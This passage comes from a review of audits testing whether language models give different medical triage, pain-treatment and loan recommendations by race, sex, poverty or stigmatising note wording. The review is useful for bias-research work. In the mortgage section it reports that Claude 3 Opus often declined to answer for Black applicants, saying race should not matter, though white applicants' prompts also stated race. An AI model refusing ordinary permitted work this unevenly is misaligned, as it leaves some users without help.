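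The largest gaps appear to come from small samples. All 12 of GPT-4o mini's published averages match fractions with a denominator of 65, and all 12 of Claude 3 Sonnet's match fractions with a denominator of 42, as they would if only 65 and 42 cases had been counted. The averages for Gemini 2.0 Flash and o3-mini, which showed no significant differences, fit 190 cases. Comparing only the highest and lowest of 12 groups also exaggerates a gap, especially in a small sample.

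An earlier, independent study supports one of the smaller effects. Llama 3.1 70B rated Black and American Indian patients 0.03 to 0.06 of a level more urgent than White patients of the same sex. In 2024, Omar and colleagues had found that the same model gave higher urgency scores to Black and Native American patients. The two teams used different cases and prompts, so their agreement is better evidence than either result alone, though an effect this small would rarely change a patient's level.

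Lee and colleagues suspect that the preference for minority patients comes from the training meant to make models behave well. They found that asking a model to reason step by step generally reduced the gaps, but GPT-4o's differences between combinations of race and sex were significant only with that instruction.

EQUITRIAGE casts more doubt on this remedy. With step-by-step reasoning, DeepSeek's net gap against women nearly doubled, from 4.4 to 8.6 points, because its flip rate rose from 12.0% to 57.5%, even though its ratio fell from 2.15 to 1.35. Agreement with the nurses fell in all five models, and Gemini 3 Flash assigned 93% of patients to the most urgent level.

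### Pain

No instrument measures pain, so a doctor must interpret what the patient says and does, which leaves room for bias. The first audit of language models on this task was Q-Pain, published by Logé and colleagues in 2021. In its 55 short cases, designed by a clinician, the model decides whether to offer an opioid and in what dose. GPT-2 and GPT-3 treated patients of some race and gender combinations significantly differently. Developers had not yet trained those models to follow instructions or to be careful about race.

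Cameron Young and colleagues found no such difference in a later audit, which the journal *Pain* put online in September 2024. They gave 40 real hospital cases to GPT-4 and Google's Gemini, varying the patient's race or ethnicity and sex in every combination, for 480 versions per model. Neither trait influenced the pain ratings or the choice, order and dose of opioids. But they reported no instability floor, and Richard Young (who is not connected to that research group) and Matthews point out that nobody knows how large a difference the audit could have missed.

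The researchers designed their own audit of November 2026 to be more informative. In a pilot, when a case stated the patient's own pain rating, the models copied it in 61% to 100% of responses, depending on the model. Such cases can't reveal bias in how a model assesses pain, because the model repeats the patient's rating instead of making its own assessment. The researchers therefore replaced the ratings with descriptions of behaviour, such as pacing the room or guarding a leg.

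In the larger of the audit's two studies, 24 configurations of 17 models gave 58,080 responses. All 24 configurations answered six cases the researchers had prepared, and 17 of them also answered 50 of the Q-Pain cases. Each patient was a Black, White, Hispanic or Asian man or woman, and the prompt either stated this or implied it with a name. The researchers compared every other group with White men. None of the 1,386 comparisons showed a statistically significant difference after correction for multiple comparisons across the whole study.

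Strong evidence shows that pain ratings differed little between patient groups. On the Q-Pain cases, the largest difference was 0.17 points on the 10-point scale, while patients with chronic pain generally need a change of about two points to notice an important difference. However, the clinical case explained between 79% and 99% of the variation in each configuration's ratings, which left little room for anything else to matter. The small model Llama 3.2 3B gave each of the six other cases one fixed rating, whoever the patient was, so its lack of bias there is very weak evidence of fairness.

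The evidence on opioids is weaker. The first study tested four small models on six cases and could not rule out differences of about 20 percentage points. For most comparisons, the audit using the Q-Pain cases ruled out differences larger than 10 points in how often a model offered an opioid. That limit is slightly below the 11-point gap between men and women in the human study. Across all comparisons, however, the audit could only rule out differences larger than 16.3 points. The clinician's reference answer in all 50 cases was to offer a low dose of an opioid, so the audit couldn't test whether models are more likely to give some groups an opioid that they should not get.

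Six differences remained significant after the less strict correction within a single configuration, and all six favoured Black patients. For example, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash with reasoning switched on offered an opioid to Black men about 10 percentage points more often than to White men. When the prompt stated race, 15 of the 17 configurations rated Black patients' pain higher on average, though typically by only 0.03 points. Young and Matthews, like Lee and colleagues, suggest that models may have learned to be careful when a prompt mentions race, but neither team tested this.

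The choice of model made a far larger difference. For the same White male patients from Q-Pain, Gemma 3 12B recommended the high dose in 6% of responses and Llama 3.2 3B in 93%.

### How Greg Baker could have misled the audit

The first study also showed that one name can create an apparent bias. When names were the only cue, Gemma 3 12B rated White men's pain slightly lower than that of each of the seven other groups, by 0.03 to 0.12 points. An auditor could have concluded that the model was biased against White men when rating pain.

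The researchers had used two names for each group, however, so they could compare the results for each name. The White men were called Greg Baker and Todd Walsh. Greg Baker received the lowest average rating of all 16 names, 7.67, while Todd Walsh received 7.77 and the other names between 7.73 and 7.83. The other groups' ratings were on average 0.133 points higher than Greg Baker's, but only 0.010 points higher than Todd Walsh's.

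Almost all of the pattern therefore came from one name. If Greg Baker had been the only White man, the audit could not have separated the effect of his name from the effect of his race and sex. The researchers did not formally test the difference between the two names, and it may be due to chance. Even so, an auditor needs at least two names per group to notice this problem, and more to estimate how much results vary between names.

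### Why the audits disagree

The audits' results differ less on a common scale than their headlines suggest. In the 2024 study by Omar and colleagues, labeling a patient as Black raised urgency by less than two percentage points, and the net gender gaps in EQUITRIAGE were at most 4.4 points with the standard prompt. The pain audit could easily have missed differences of that size in opioid offers. The very large effects in the Omar studies were for sexual orientation, gender identity and housing, which the pain audit didn't vary.

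Some of the remaining disagreement arises because not every audit measured how often a model's answer changes when the same prompt is rerun. Of the possible explanations, this is the one the evidence can test best. It accounts for much of the contrast between EQUITRIAGE's high flip rates and the pain audit's null result. In the pain audit, changing the patient also changed many answers, but about as often as rerunning the same prompt did. Random changes don't explain why DeepSeek's triage answers shifted consistently in one direction. They also don't explain the differences in average recommendations that Omar and colleagues found, because random changes largely cancel out over hundreds of cases.

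The evidence that newer models are less biased is mixed. On the Q-Pain cases, GPT-2 and GPT-3 showed differences in treatment, while models from 2025 and 2026 showed none that remained after full correction. This is the best evidence of progress because the cases were the same, although the prompts and answer format had changed. But Gemini 3 Flash, one of the newer models in any of these audits, still disadvantaged women in triage. GPT-4 produced both the stereotyped patients in Zack's study and the null result in *Pain*, so the model's age can't fully explain the results.

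In the 2024 Omar study, the effect of the labels depended on the question, even though all nine models were given the same cases with the same labels. All nine showed significant differences in mental health recommendations, but only two did in triage. This may be because a short case often gives less clear reasons for a mental health assessment than for urgent treatment, so the label has more influence. Labels seem to have affected pain ratings least, since the medical problem determined nearly all of the answer.

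Short, constrained answers are a less convincing explanation. The pain audit required a few fixed fields and a one-sentence reason, which could suppress a bias that a longer reply would reveal. But the 2024 Omar study found large differences even though its models only had to choose among fixed options. In the pain audit, letting models reason before they answered significantly changed only one of the group differences. None of these audits gave the same models the same cases in both short and free-text formats, so the effect of format alone is unknown.

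It is also unclear whether differences between the triage and pain results come from the model or the task, because EQUITRIAGE and the pain audit have no model in common. DeepSeek V3.1 disadvantaged women in triage, while DeepSeek V4.1 Flash showed no such pattern in pain treatment. The reason could be the newer version or the different task, and running both versions on both sets of cases would show which.

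## Do poverty, stigma and the wording of the record change the advice?

Most audits that have tested poverty, stigma or the wording of the record found that they change a model's advice. If a patient's record mentions frequent emergency visits or a psychiatric crisis, or describes him as "insisting" that he is in pain, a model may give him lower priority or recommend less treatment. These effects are often larger than the effect of stating the patient's race, though they vary a lot between models.

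One likely reason is that a stated race is easy to recognise and developers train models to be careful about it, while heroin use or a missed appointment looks like an ordinary medical fact. A doctor's phrasing can also convey a judgement. From "claims to be in pain", the reader can infer that whoever examined the patient had doubts. Trusting a colleague's judgement is often sensible, but it can also pass on a prejudice. *Artificial Intolerance* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which doctors who read a stigmatising note recommended less aggressive treatment than doctors who read a neutral one.

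### Checking the answer against what happened next

In October 2026, Philip Jarrett and colleagues published an audit in *npj Digital Medicine* that judged changed decisions against what later happened to the patients. They used emergency records from Stanford and from Beth Israel Deaconess in Massachusetts, according to UT Southwestern's *Artificial intelligence-enabled triage tools may reflect human biases* (2026). They paired patients who looked about equally ill on arrival, only one of whom later deteriorated, and asked three open models which patient should come first. When the records contained only neutral clinical information, all three models chose the patient who later deteriorated much more often than expected by chance.

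The researchers then added one detail to that patient's summary and asked again. They counted a switch as harmful if the model moved away from choosing the patient who would get worse. They made 221,556 comparisons with 18 kinds of detail (Alexander, 2026, *Scientists tested AI tools that help ERs decide who goes first*). Describing the patient as a frequent visitor caused harmful switches in every model and at both hospitals, in up to 9.4% of comparisons. Mentioning a psychiatric history caused them in up to 9.5%. Race, language and insurance status caused no consistent harm. Some switches may have been random, but randomness would have affected the race and insurance comparisons too, so it probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

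Stigmatising wording of a detail did more harm than neutral wording in every case, by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points. But some pairs differed in more than tone. One compared "opioid use disorder, on maintenance therapy" with "active IV drug use, heroin, last use today". These phrases describe different medical situations, so the comparison can't separate the effect of stigma from the effect of the facts. If anything, recent injection is a reason for more concern, which makes giving the patient a lower priority harder to defend.

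The audit measures how much a label can hurt a patient who is in danger, not whether using the label makes a model less accurate overall. If frequent visitors really deteriorate less often than other patients who look equally ill, a model that used this fact would choose correctly more often across all patients. But the test would record only its mistakes, because the researchers always attached the label to the patient who got worse.

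The models also chose between only two patients, while a triage nurse has to rank a whole waiting room. The results depended strongly on the model, and Jarrett recommends testing each tool against real patient outcomes before use.

### One doubting sentence

Huang and colleagues isolated the wording more carefully in May 2026. Clinical experts wrote one neutral vignette for each of four conditions that often attract stigma: sickle cell disease, obesity, cirrhosis and fibromyalgia (a condition of widespread pain that no laboratory test can confirm). The researchers then replaced up to 21 words, phrases or sentences in each vignette with stigmatising ones, and left vital signs and test results unchanged. They used three kinds:

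| Kind | Neutral version | Stigmatising version |
|---|---|---|
| **Doubt** | "still has 10/10 pain" | "is insisting that his pain is 'still a 10'" |
| **Blame** | has had difficulty getting to the pharmacy, so has not taken his medicine consistently | has been "intermittently noncompliant" because of "trouble" getting to the pharmacy |
| **Maligning** | has 8 to 10 pain crises a year and typically needs opioids for them | "is narcotic dependent and in our ED frequently" |

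Nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, then chose among four treatment options. The least intensive option scored 0, the two intermediate ones 50 and the most intensive 100. For a patient with sickle cell pain, the options ranged from the non-opioid ketorolac to a high dose of the strong opioid hydromorphone. The researchers made 128 versions of each text with different names, ages and other personal details, which gave a total of 69,120 treatment decisions.

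All nine models tended to choose less intensive treatment after reading stigmatising language. A single stigmatising sentence changed the decisions significantly, and the scores fell further as the number of sentences rose to seven. Language expressing doubt reduced treatment the most. Fibromyalgia decisions were affected more than those for any other condition, perhaps because the models had little objective evidence to counter the doubt. Qwen3.5 and DeepSeek V3.1 changed their decisions the most and GLM-5 the least. In every comparison, the wording had a far larger effect than the patient's demographic details.

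The treatment decisions all came from four clinical cases, and the researchers did not test a neutral rewording for comparison, a control that Yang and colleagues found to be important. However, the scores moved further in the same direction with each added stigmatizing sentence. Random sensitivity to wording would not produce this dose-response pattern, so it is good evidence that the stigma itself matters. Some substitutions also changed the medical evidence. For example, "poor effort" on a movement test suggests something different from movement limited by discomfort. The scoring also treats more care as better care, which is not always true of opioids.

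Family and friends can have a similar effect when they play down a patient's symptoms. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* tested OpenAI's consumer health tool, launched in January 2026, on 60 vignettes under 16 conditions each. In borderline cases, the odds of a changed recommendation were 11.7 times as high when family or friends played down the symptoms (95% confidence interval 3.7 to 36.6), and most changes were towards less urgent care. The patient's race, sex and barriers to care had no significant effect, but the study could not exclude differences large enough to matter.

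### Can a model correct for the wording?

Huang and colleagues tried two remedies, each on the model most affected in a given condition. Setting the model's reasoning to high reduced the bias but did not remove it, and helped much less when the vignette contained many stigmatising sentences. Having the model rewrite the note in neutral language and then decide from its own version worked less well than the high reasoning setting.

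The researchers conclude that models struggle to recognise stigmatising language even though it influences them. Other evidence suggests that this depends on training. George Mason University's *Can AI help make medical records less biased* (2026) reports that the largest model in one study correctly identified 94% of stigmatising passages but only 47% of neutral ones. The smallest correctly identified 2% of stigmatising passages and 99.7% of neutral ones. Neither would be much use as a filter, since the largest flags too many passages and the smallest flags almost none. All the models improved when they were given an example.

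Training a model for the task worked far better. In *Detecting stigmatizing language in clinical notes with large language models*, the small model Llama 3 8B, after training on labelled intensive care notes, classified notes with 97.2% accuracy, and with 97.9% accuracy on notes from another health system. A hospital could therefore run a separate detector on each note before it reaches the model that gives advice. But detecting a loaded phrase is easier than replacing it without losing information, because a word like "noncompliant" may be the only sign in the record that a patient has not been taking his medicine.

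### When the model writes the record

Models also write notes and summaries, so they can pass on stigmatising language as well as be influenced by it. *Detecting stigmatizing language with large language models* points out that staff already copy such terms from one note to the next, where other clinicians read them. A summary can make this worse if it keeps the label and drops the context, for example by reducing a patient's difficulty getting to the pharmacy to "noncompliant".

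Models also generate and amplify biased language themselves while reasoning about real patients, as Yesil Science (2026) reports in *Large Language Models Generate Stigmatizing Language During Reasoning Over Real-World Clinical Data*. This complicates the case for reasoning as a remedy, because written-out reasoning may improve the final decision and still show the doctor a damaging phrase.

Huang and colleagues looked for a related effect with a questionnaire designed to measure clinicians' attitudes towards patients, including how much they respect the patient and how likely they think the patient is to exaggerate discomfort. Stigmatising notes lowered the scores for all nine models in all four conditions, even where treatment recommendations hardly changed. Blame had the largest effect on the scores, which fell most for sickle cell disease.

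A questionnaire can't show that the model's internal representation of the patient has deteriorated, though the researchers take the drop as evidence that it has. Some of the drop may simply reflect reading comprehension, since past noncompliance is a reason to predict that a patient will ignore medical advice. The result is still a reason for caution about letting models draft letters and notes, because the same negative description could appear in the text even when the treatment is right.

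### Does poverty lower a child's priority?

*Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (Aljohani, Ho and colleagues, October 2026) directly tested the effect of social circumstances. The researchers asked ten open models to assign Emergency Severity Index levels to 352 real cases from a children's emergency department. They then added one line of context, such as the family's insurance or housing, and asked again. The prompt told the models to ignore these details. The researchers dropped one model because its answers agreed across five unchanged runs in under 4% of cases. The other nine almost always repeated their answers.

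The table shows how often one added line changed a child's level:

| Model | Medical training | Changed by a line on race or language | Changed by a line on money or housing | Less urgent after money or housing line | More urgent after money or housing line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, fine-tuned for triage | Yes | 4.6% | 5.1% | 3.6% | 1.6% |
| MedLLaMA2 7B | Yes | 10.5% | 6.7% | 2.6% | 4.1% |
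| Qwen2.5 7B | No | 19.2% | 16.8% | 11.5% | 5.3% |
| MedGemma 4B | Yes | 12.6% | 20.3% | 16.3% | 3.9% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | No | 22.8% | 25.8% | 11.9% | 13.9% |
| MedGemma 27B | Yes | 40.5% | 41.0% | 37.3% | 3.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | No | 52.8% | 56.8% | 26.3% | 30.6% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | No | 57.7% | 58.6% | 27.0% | 31.6% |
| MedGemma 27B, text-only | Yes | 71.7% | 70.7% | 48.2% | 22.5% |

Neither size nor medical training reliably reduced the changes. GPT-OSS-120B is six times as large as GPT-OSS-20B but was nearly as sensitive, and medical models ranked both near the top and at the bottom of the table. The exact ranking is less certain because the paper also gives an overall rate of about 17% for the text-only MedGemma across all kinds of added line, which is too low to be consistent with the rates above. The type of case also mattered, as the two GPT-OSS models changed only 26% to 29% of their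 answers on 245 textbook-style vignettes.

Like the figures from Omar and colleagues, these rates come from comparisons with an unlabelled case, so they don't show whether the models treated poor children worse. For the original Qwen2.5 7B, adding a line that said the child had commercial insurance changed 19.9% of answers, and adding one that said the child had no insurance changed 19.6%. Much of the effect therefore came from adding any line at all. In *Uncovering Latent Bias in LLM-Based Emergency Department Triage Through Proxy Variables*, Zhang (2026) similarly found that some details shifted triage whether they were worded positively or negatively.

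In the same Qwen model, stable housing lowered the child's urgency rating in 18.2% of cases and raised it in 0.6%, while homelessness lowered it in 2.6% and raised it in 15.6%. The model also rated children from low-income areas as more urgent than children from high-income ones. Poverty raised a child's priority here, which fits the 2025 finding by Omar and colleagues that models sent homeless patients to urgent care more often.

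A psychiatric history also mostly raised urgency in this model, and frequent visits lowered it no more than having no recent visits did. These results differ from Jarrett's, and there are several possible explanations. The patients here were children, the models were probably different, and each model assigned an urgency level to one child at a time instead of choosing between two patients.

The fine-tuned model's stability is promising. Aljohani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B on about 117,000 vignettes with triage levels from nurses. To check that it wasn't ignoring every added line, they added serious symptoms. It raised the urgency in every case when the child was having a seizure and in 89.8% of cases when the child was in severe pain. They reported this check only for the two 7B Qwen models, so MedLLaMA2's low rates could mean that it ignores added information in general. Fine-tuning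 may also have taught the model the nurses' biases, and it rated 10.5% of children as less urgent when the added line described their arrival during a busy night or weekend. The textbook-style vignettes may not be a fully independent test of the model either, because its training data included 245 vignettes of the same type.

### Less certainty, larger gaps

The effect of a social detail also depends on how clear the rest of the case is. *Sociodemographic bias in LLMs' clinical decision-making for dizziness* (Tessler, Omar and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models 100 invented emergency cases of dizziness, a symptom with causes ranging from harmless to life-threatening. Each case had one neutral version and 33 that added a social or demographic description. Each model answered five yes-or-no questions about every version ten times, for a total of 2.04 million answers.

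The largest differences were in mental health referrals when the diagnosis was unclear. Compared with the neutral version, models recommended a referral less often for homeless patients (by 7.7 percentage points), Black homeless patients (9.1 points) and Black transgender women (12.2 points). Clearer diagnostic information reduced the gaps. The models also recommended brain imaging 4 points more often for patients with low incomes.

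The newer study's results for homeless and low-income patients are the opposite of what Omar and colleagues found in 2025. It tested different models on a single symptom. The same label may therefore not always shift the advice in the same direction.

### When the answer should change

Some social details should affect medical decisions. A fever in someone who injects drugs can mean an infection of the heart valves, so drug use is a reason for more urgent care. A homeless patient may have nowhere to keep insulin cold or recover from an operation, which can justify a hospital bed for a problem that others could manage at home. But neither detail makes chest pain less dangerous. An auditor therefore has to consider which detail caused the change, which decision changed, and in which direction.

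Aljohani and colleagues dealt with this by deciding in advance which details should affect a triage level. They ruled out race, language, insurance, income and housing unless these changed the severity of the illness or the information available about it. A recent hospital stay, an ambulance crew's warning or concerns about safety at home might legitimately affect the level. They called every change in triage level "counterfactual sensitivity" and reserved "potential bias" for changes without a clinical reason.

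Even with such a list, it can be hard to tell whether a change is harmful. A mental health referral for a dizzy homeless patient could meet a real need or be a way to dismiss a physical illness. Neither the increase in referrals that Omar and colleagues found nor the decrease in the dizziness study is clearly an error without more information about the patient.

A model can also give a relevant detail too much weight. Age matters in medicine, and infants can get worse quickly. *Assessing acuity in pediatric emergency department triage* had a model compare infants with adolescents and identify the more urgent patient. The model was right nearly 90% of the time when that patient was the infant, but only half the time, no better than chance, when it was the adolescent.

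Outcomes can show whether the model gave a detail the right weight, but they partly reflect the care that patients received. If doctors admit homeless patients because those patients have nowhere else to go, homelessness will look like a sign of severe illness in the admissions data. If staff take frequent visitors less seriously, they may not record some of the times those patients got worse.

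## Do models recommend different loan terms for identical applicants?

Several models from 2023 and 2024 recommended worse mortgage terms for Black applicants than for white applicants with identical finances. The few tests of newer models mostly show small differences, often in the opposite direction. The largest gaps in the main studies come from prompts that stated the applicant's race, which a lender may not use in its decision.

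Underwriting is when a lender assesses the risk of a loan and decides whether to make it and at what interest rate. Mortgage lenders rely heavily on three numbers. The credit score summarises how reliably the applicant has repaid past debts, the debt-to-income ratio is the applicant's debt payments divided by their income, and the loan-to-value ratio is the loan amount divided by the price of the home.

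Under the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act (HMDA), US lenders report their mortgage applications to the government, which publishes much of the data. The public file covers both approved and denied applications. It includes the applicant's race, income and state, the debt-to-income and loan-to-value ratios, the loan size and the lender's decision, but not the credit score.

### A thousand real applications

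The best-known audit of this kind is *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs*, by Bowen, Stein and colleagues (2024, revised August 2025). They took 1,000 real mortgage applications from 2022 from Home Mortgage Disclosure Act (HMDA) data and made six versions of each, one for every combination of stated race (Black or white) and credit score (640, 715 or 790). In April 2024, they asked GPT-4 Turbo, at temperature 0, whether to approve each version and what interest rate to offer, from 3% to 10%.

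GPT-4 Turbo's approval rate was 8.5 percentage points lower for Black applicants, and the interest rates it suggested for them were 0.35 percentage points higher. These gaps remained even though each prompt contained six financial figures. Salinas and colleagues had nearly eliminated most of the gaps in their own test by giving GPT-4 one outside estimate.

The researchers also converted the gaps into credit-score points. The scores they assigned had a standard deviation of 61 points, and an increase of that size raised GPT-4 Turbo's approvals by 4.3 percentage points. The approval gap of 8.5 percentage points is therefore equivalent to 8.5/4.3 × 61, or about 120 credit-score points, and the interest-rate gap is equivalent to about 30. Press reports of the 2024 version gave these figures, which apply only to GPT-4 Turbo. On average across the models tested, Black applicants needed scores about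 52 points higher to be approved equally often and 22 points higher to get the same interest rate.

Eight models answered the same prompts:

| Model | White applicants approved | Black applicants approved | Extra interest for Black applicants, in basis points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 97% | 96% | 19 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 84% | 74% | 24 |
| Llama 3 8B | 100% | 100% | 7 |
| Llama 3 70B | 99% | 99% | 24 |
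| GPT-3.5 Turbo (2023) | 74% | 42% | 47 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (2024) | 90% | 82% | 37 |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 87% | 87% | 9 |
| GPT-4 Turbo (2024) | 96% | 87% | 35 |

All eight models suggested significantly higher interest rates for Black applicants, but their approval gaps ranged from zero to 32 percentage points. The average gap of 52 credit-score points doesn't show this variation. It can also mislead, because converting a gap to credit-score points means dividing it by the model's sensitivity to credit scores. Claude 3 Sonnet approved nearly everybody whatever their score, so its gap of 1.1 percentage points converts to about 75 credit-score points. The 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo had a gap almost 30 times as large, but it relied heavily on the score, so its gap converts to only about 67.

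Claude 3 Opus gave usable answers for nearly all the white applicants but only 74% of the Black applicants. It often declined to answer on the grounds that race should not be a factor, although the prompts for white applicants also stated their race.

The researchers did not measure an instability floor, but random changes would not favour one group so consistently over 3,000 pairs. The size of the gap was less consistent. When they repeated the GPT-4 Turbo test in July 2024, the approval gap rose from 8.5 to 13.5 percentage points, and the rate gap rose from 35 to 44 basis points.

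### Weaker applications and weaker cues

The gaps in GPT-4 Turbo's recommendations were larger for applicants with low credit scores. At a score of 654, one standard deviation below the average, the gap was 13.3 percentage points in approvals and 47 basis points in interest rates. On an average loan of $334,000, the Black applicant would pay about $35,700 more in interest over 30 years because of the higher rate.

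The approval gap may have been smaller among stronger applications partly because GPT-4 Turbo approved almost all of them, which left little room for a difference. Bowen and colleagues also analysed the approvals in log odds, which allows for this. In that analysis, the extra penalty at low scores was statistically significant in only one of two versions, and the extra penalties for high debts and small deposits were significant in neither. Interest rates had more room to vary, so they are better evidence that weaker applicants faced a larger penalty.

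Other labels had smaller effects. Calling the applicant Hispanic raised the suggested rate by 12 basis points compared with a prompt that mentioned no race, while calling the applicant white or Asian lowered it by 5 or 6. The suggested rate was 17 basis points higher for 70-year-olds than for 30-year-olds. The model's recommendations for men and women did not differ significantly.

A lender's model is more likely to receive a name or an address than a racial label, so the researchers replaced the label with names that more than 80% of people in an earlier survey had perceived as Black or as white. The gap fell to 1.3 percentage points in approvals and 10 basis points in rates, which is 15% to 29% of the gap with an explicit label. They also compared the cities with the highest and lowest share of Black residents in each state. Rates were 6 basis points higher in the cities with more Black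 residents, but approvals did not differ significantly. In 12 states, the two cities' shares differed by less than 5 percentage points, so the city was often a weak indicator of race. Cities, like names, can suggest wealth as well as race.

### Comparison with real lenders

HMDA data don't show whether borrowers later missed payments, so Bowen and colleagues matched 1,000 approved loans with records from Freddie Mac, a company that buys mortgages from lenders. These records include true credit scores and later payments.

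When the prompt left out race, GPT-4 Turbo's suggested rates correlated with the premiums that real lenders had charged, and predicted late payments better than those premiums did. When the model's rate was one standard deviation higher, the borrower was 5.9 percentage points more likely to fall 30 days behind on payments, compared with 2.7 points for the same increase in the lender's premium. Once the researchers controlled for credit score, the model's rate no longer added significant information, so most of its advantage came from relying on the score.

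On average, the model suggested a rate 30 basis points higher for Black borrowers even when it was not told their race. Nearly all of this gap disappeared when the researchers accounted for the credit score and the two ratios, and the same was true of real lenders' pricing. But when the prompt stated the borrower's true race, the model suggested 43 basis points more for Black borrowers than for white borrowers with the same score and ratios.

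The researchers found no significant difference between Black and white borrowers in missed payments, and concluded that the extra interest was unlikely to maximise profit. But they could easily have missed a real difference in risk. The estimated difference was 1.1 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −7 to 9, in a sample where just under 10% of borrowers fell behind. The sample also excluded all applicants whom lenders had rejected.

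### Telling the model to "use no bias"

Bowen and colleagues then added the sentence "You should use no bias in making this decision" before each question. The approval gap disappeared, and the interest rate gap fell from 35 to 14 basis points. The change did not hurt white applicants, whose approval rate hardly changed and whose suggested interest rate fell by 11 basis points.

A second instruction, to comply with fair lending laws, worked less well. It closed about 70% of the approval gap and 30% of the interest rate gap, but partly by making the model stricter. The approval rate for white applicants fell by 4 percentage points, and suggested interest rates rose by 18 basis points for white applicants and 7.5 for Black applicants. An auditor who looked only at the gaps would have counted this as an improvement, even though Black applicants would have paid more interest.

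The researchers tested both instructions only on GPT-4 Turbo and don't claim that the instructions suit every use. Telling models to ignore demographics did not reliably help in emergency triage, and *Hidden in the Reasons* (2026) reports that anti-bias prompts sometimes widened gaps in mortgage decisions.

### Changing the model from the inside

Cook and Kazinnik (2025), in *Social Group Bias in AI Finance*, argue that such instructions may mask a bias without removing it. In July 2024, they tested five open models, whose internal calculations they could inspect and alter. They simulated 197 applicants with finances similar to those in 2019 mortgage data and asked each model what interest rate to offer.

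In the first test, the model saw only the applicant's race and credit score. The second added income, the loan amount and the two ratios. The third gave the same finances but replaced race with a university, either Howard, which is historically Black, or Brigham Young, which has very few Black students. The table shows how many extra basis points of interest the models suggested for the Black applicant, or for the one from Howard:

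| Model | Race and credit score only | Race and full finances | University and full finances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59 | 5 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 13 | 32 | 16 |
| Mistral 7B | 20 | 14 | 1 |
| Command R | −97 | 23 | 12 |
| Command R+ | 10 | 16 | 12 |

Giving the models more financial detail did not reliably reduce the racial gap. It nearly eliminated the gap in Llama 3.1 8B but more than doubled it in Llama 3.1 70B, and Command R went from strongly favouring Black applicants to charging them more. With full finances and a stated race, the gap in four of the five models exceeded the 6.5 basis points that an earlier study found among human lenders after similar adjustments. The university results are harder to interpret because nearly all Brigham Young students are Mormon, so naming the university signals religion as well as race.

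Mistral's suggestions also depended on the race of the loan officer it was told to play. When the prompt gave only the applicant's race and credit score, Mistral suggested interest rates 31 basis points higher for Black applicants when playing a white loan officer, and 37 lower when playing a Black one. When the prompt included the applicant's full finances, it suggested higher rates for Black applicants in both roles, by 14 basis points as a white officer and 7 as a Black one.

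To reduce the gaps, Cook and Kazinnik first gave each model pairs of sentences that differed only in the word "Black" or "white". They recorded how the model's internal activity differed within each pair and extracted the pattern common to these differences, called a control vector. They then added or subtracted a small multiple of this vector while the model processed an application, and searched for the multiple that made the racial gap smallest.

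The average gap fell by 33% across models and tests, and the largest reduction was about 70%. When applications included full finances and stated the applicant's race, Mistral's gap fell from 14 to 4 basis points, but Llama 3.1 8B's fell only from 6.5 to 6.1.

This method can close the gap by leaving one group worse off and the other no better off. The researchers adjusted the model for one group only, and in some cases the gap was smallest when they moved white applicants to the terms offered to Black applicants. A lender would also need to know each applicant's race to apply the adjustment as tested, and running the model differently for one race looks a lot like disparate treatment. The gains may be smaller on new applicants, because the researchers appear to have chosen the best multiple using the same 197 profiles they used to measure the improvement.

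### The same table, written differently

A loan file is mostly a table, which someone has to convert into text for a language model. In *Accept or Deny?*, Azime, Kanubala and colleagues (2025) tested whether the format of that text matters. They gave ten open models, including two trained for finance, loan data from Ghana, Germany and the United States. Some formats listed labelled fields, such as "age: 32, sex: female", while another used a sentence, such as "A 32-year-old female is applying for a loan".

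The comparison of women and men used two fairness scores. Statistical parity measures the gap in approval rates. Equality of opportunity measures the same gap, but only among applicants labeled in the data as deserving approval. Both scores compare groups of real applicants instead of pairs of applications that differ only in gender, so a gap alone does not establish bias.

Two of the formats closer to ordinary language tended to give more accurate predictions but larger gender gaps. The best format varied with the model and the country. Adding solved examples to the prompt also made predictions more accurate, but with eight examples, equality-of-opportunity gaps exceeded 10 percentage points for some formats in the Ghanaian data.

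Much of this may be noise. With the default format, the largest equality-of-opportunity gaps were 17 points in the US data, for a version of Gemma 2 27B, and 16 points in the German data, for one of the finance models. When the researchers instead made decisions at random, which cannot depend on sex, the gaps were 35 and 38 points in the same datasets, probably because the test sets were small.

A model that denies everyone treats women and men equally, so a score of zero is not reassuring either. The models often gave nearly everyone the same answer, and with the default format none of them predicted better than logistic regression, a simple statistical method. The study is therefore stronger evidence that the format changes a model's predictions than that it changes fairness. A lender that rewrites its template still has reason to repeat its bias audit.

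### Have newer models reversed the gap?

All the models in these three studies date from 2024 or earlier. In *White Men Without Degrees Receive the Lowest Ratings from Large Language Models*, Chupilkin (2026) asked 18 newer models to rate an application for a $10,000 personal loan from 0 to 100. On average, they rated Black applicants 0.94 points higher than white ones and women 0.53 points higher than men. Fourteen of the 18 favoured Black applicants, while Claude Sonnet 5 favoured white ones.

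Other recent results also differ from those of 2024. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, found that Claude Sonnet 4 approved loans 3.7 percentage points more often for applicants from minority religions. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026) reports no bias in a model's mortgage decisions when only the applicant's name changed.

Changes in training could explain the reversal, but the tests also differed. All of Chupilkin's applicants had the same finances, including a credit score of 680, so his test can't show how the models treat weaker applicants, for whom GPT-4 Turbo's gaps were largest. A one-point difference in a rating that averages 77 would rarely change a decision. Running the 2024 prompts on current models would show how much of the reversal comes from changes in the models.

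### How close is this to real lending?

None of these studies tested a lender's own system. Bowen and colleagues don't expect lenders to use an off-the-shelf model for underwriting, and Cook and Kazinnik acknowledge that doing so isn't standard practice. US lenders collect data on race for later checks but aren't allowed to use it in lending decisions. Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo (2025) say in *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?* that the automated systems that already help lenders underwrite mortgages are race-blind. They found that applicants' risk explained most of the racial gap in real denials, leaving a gap of 1 to 2 percentage points.

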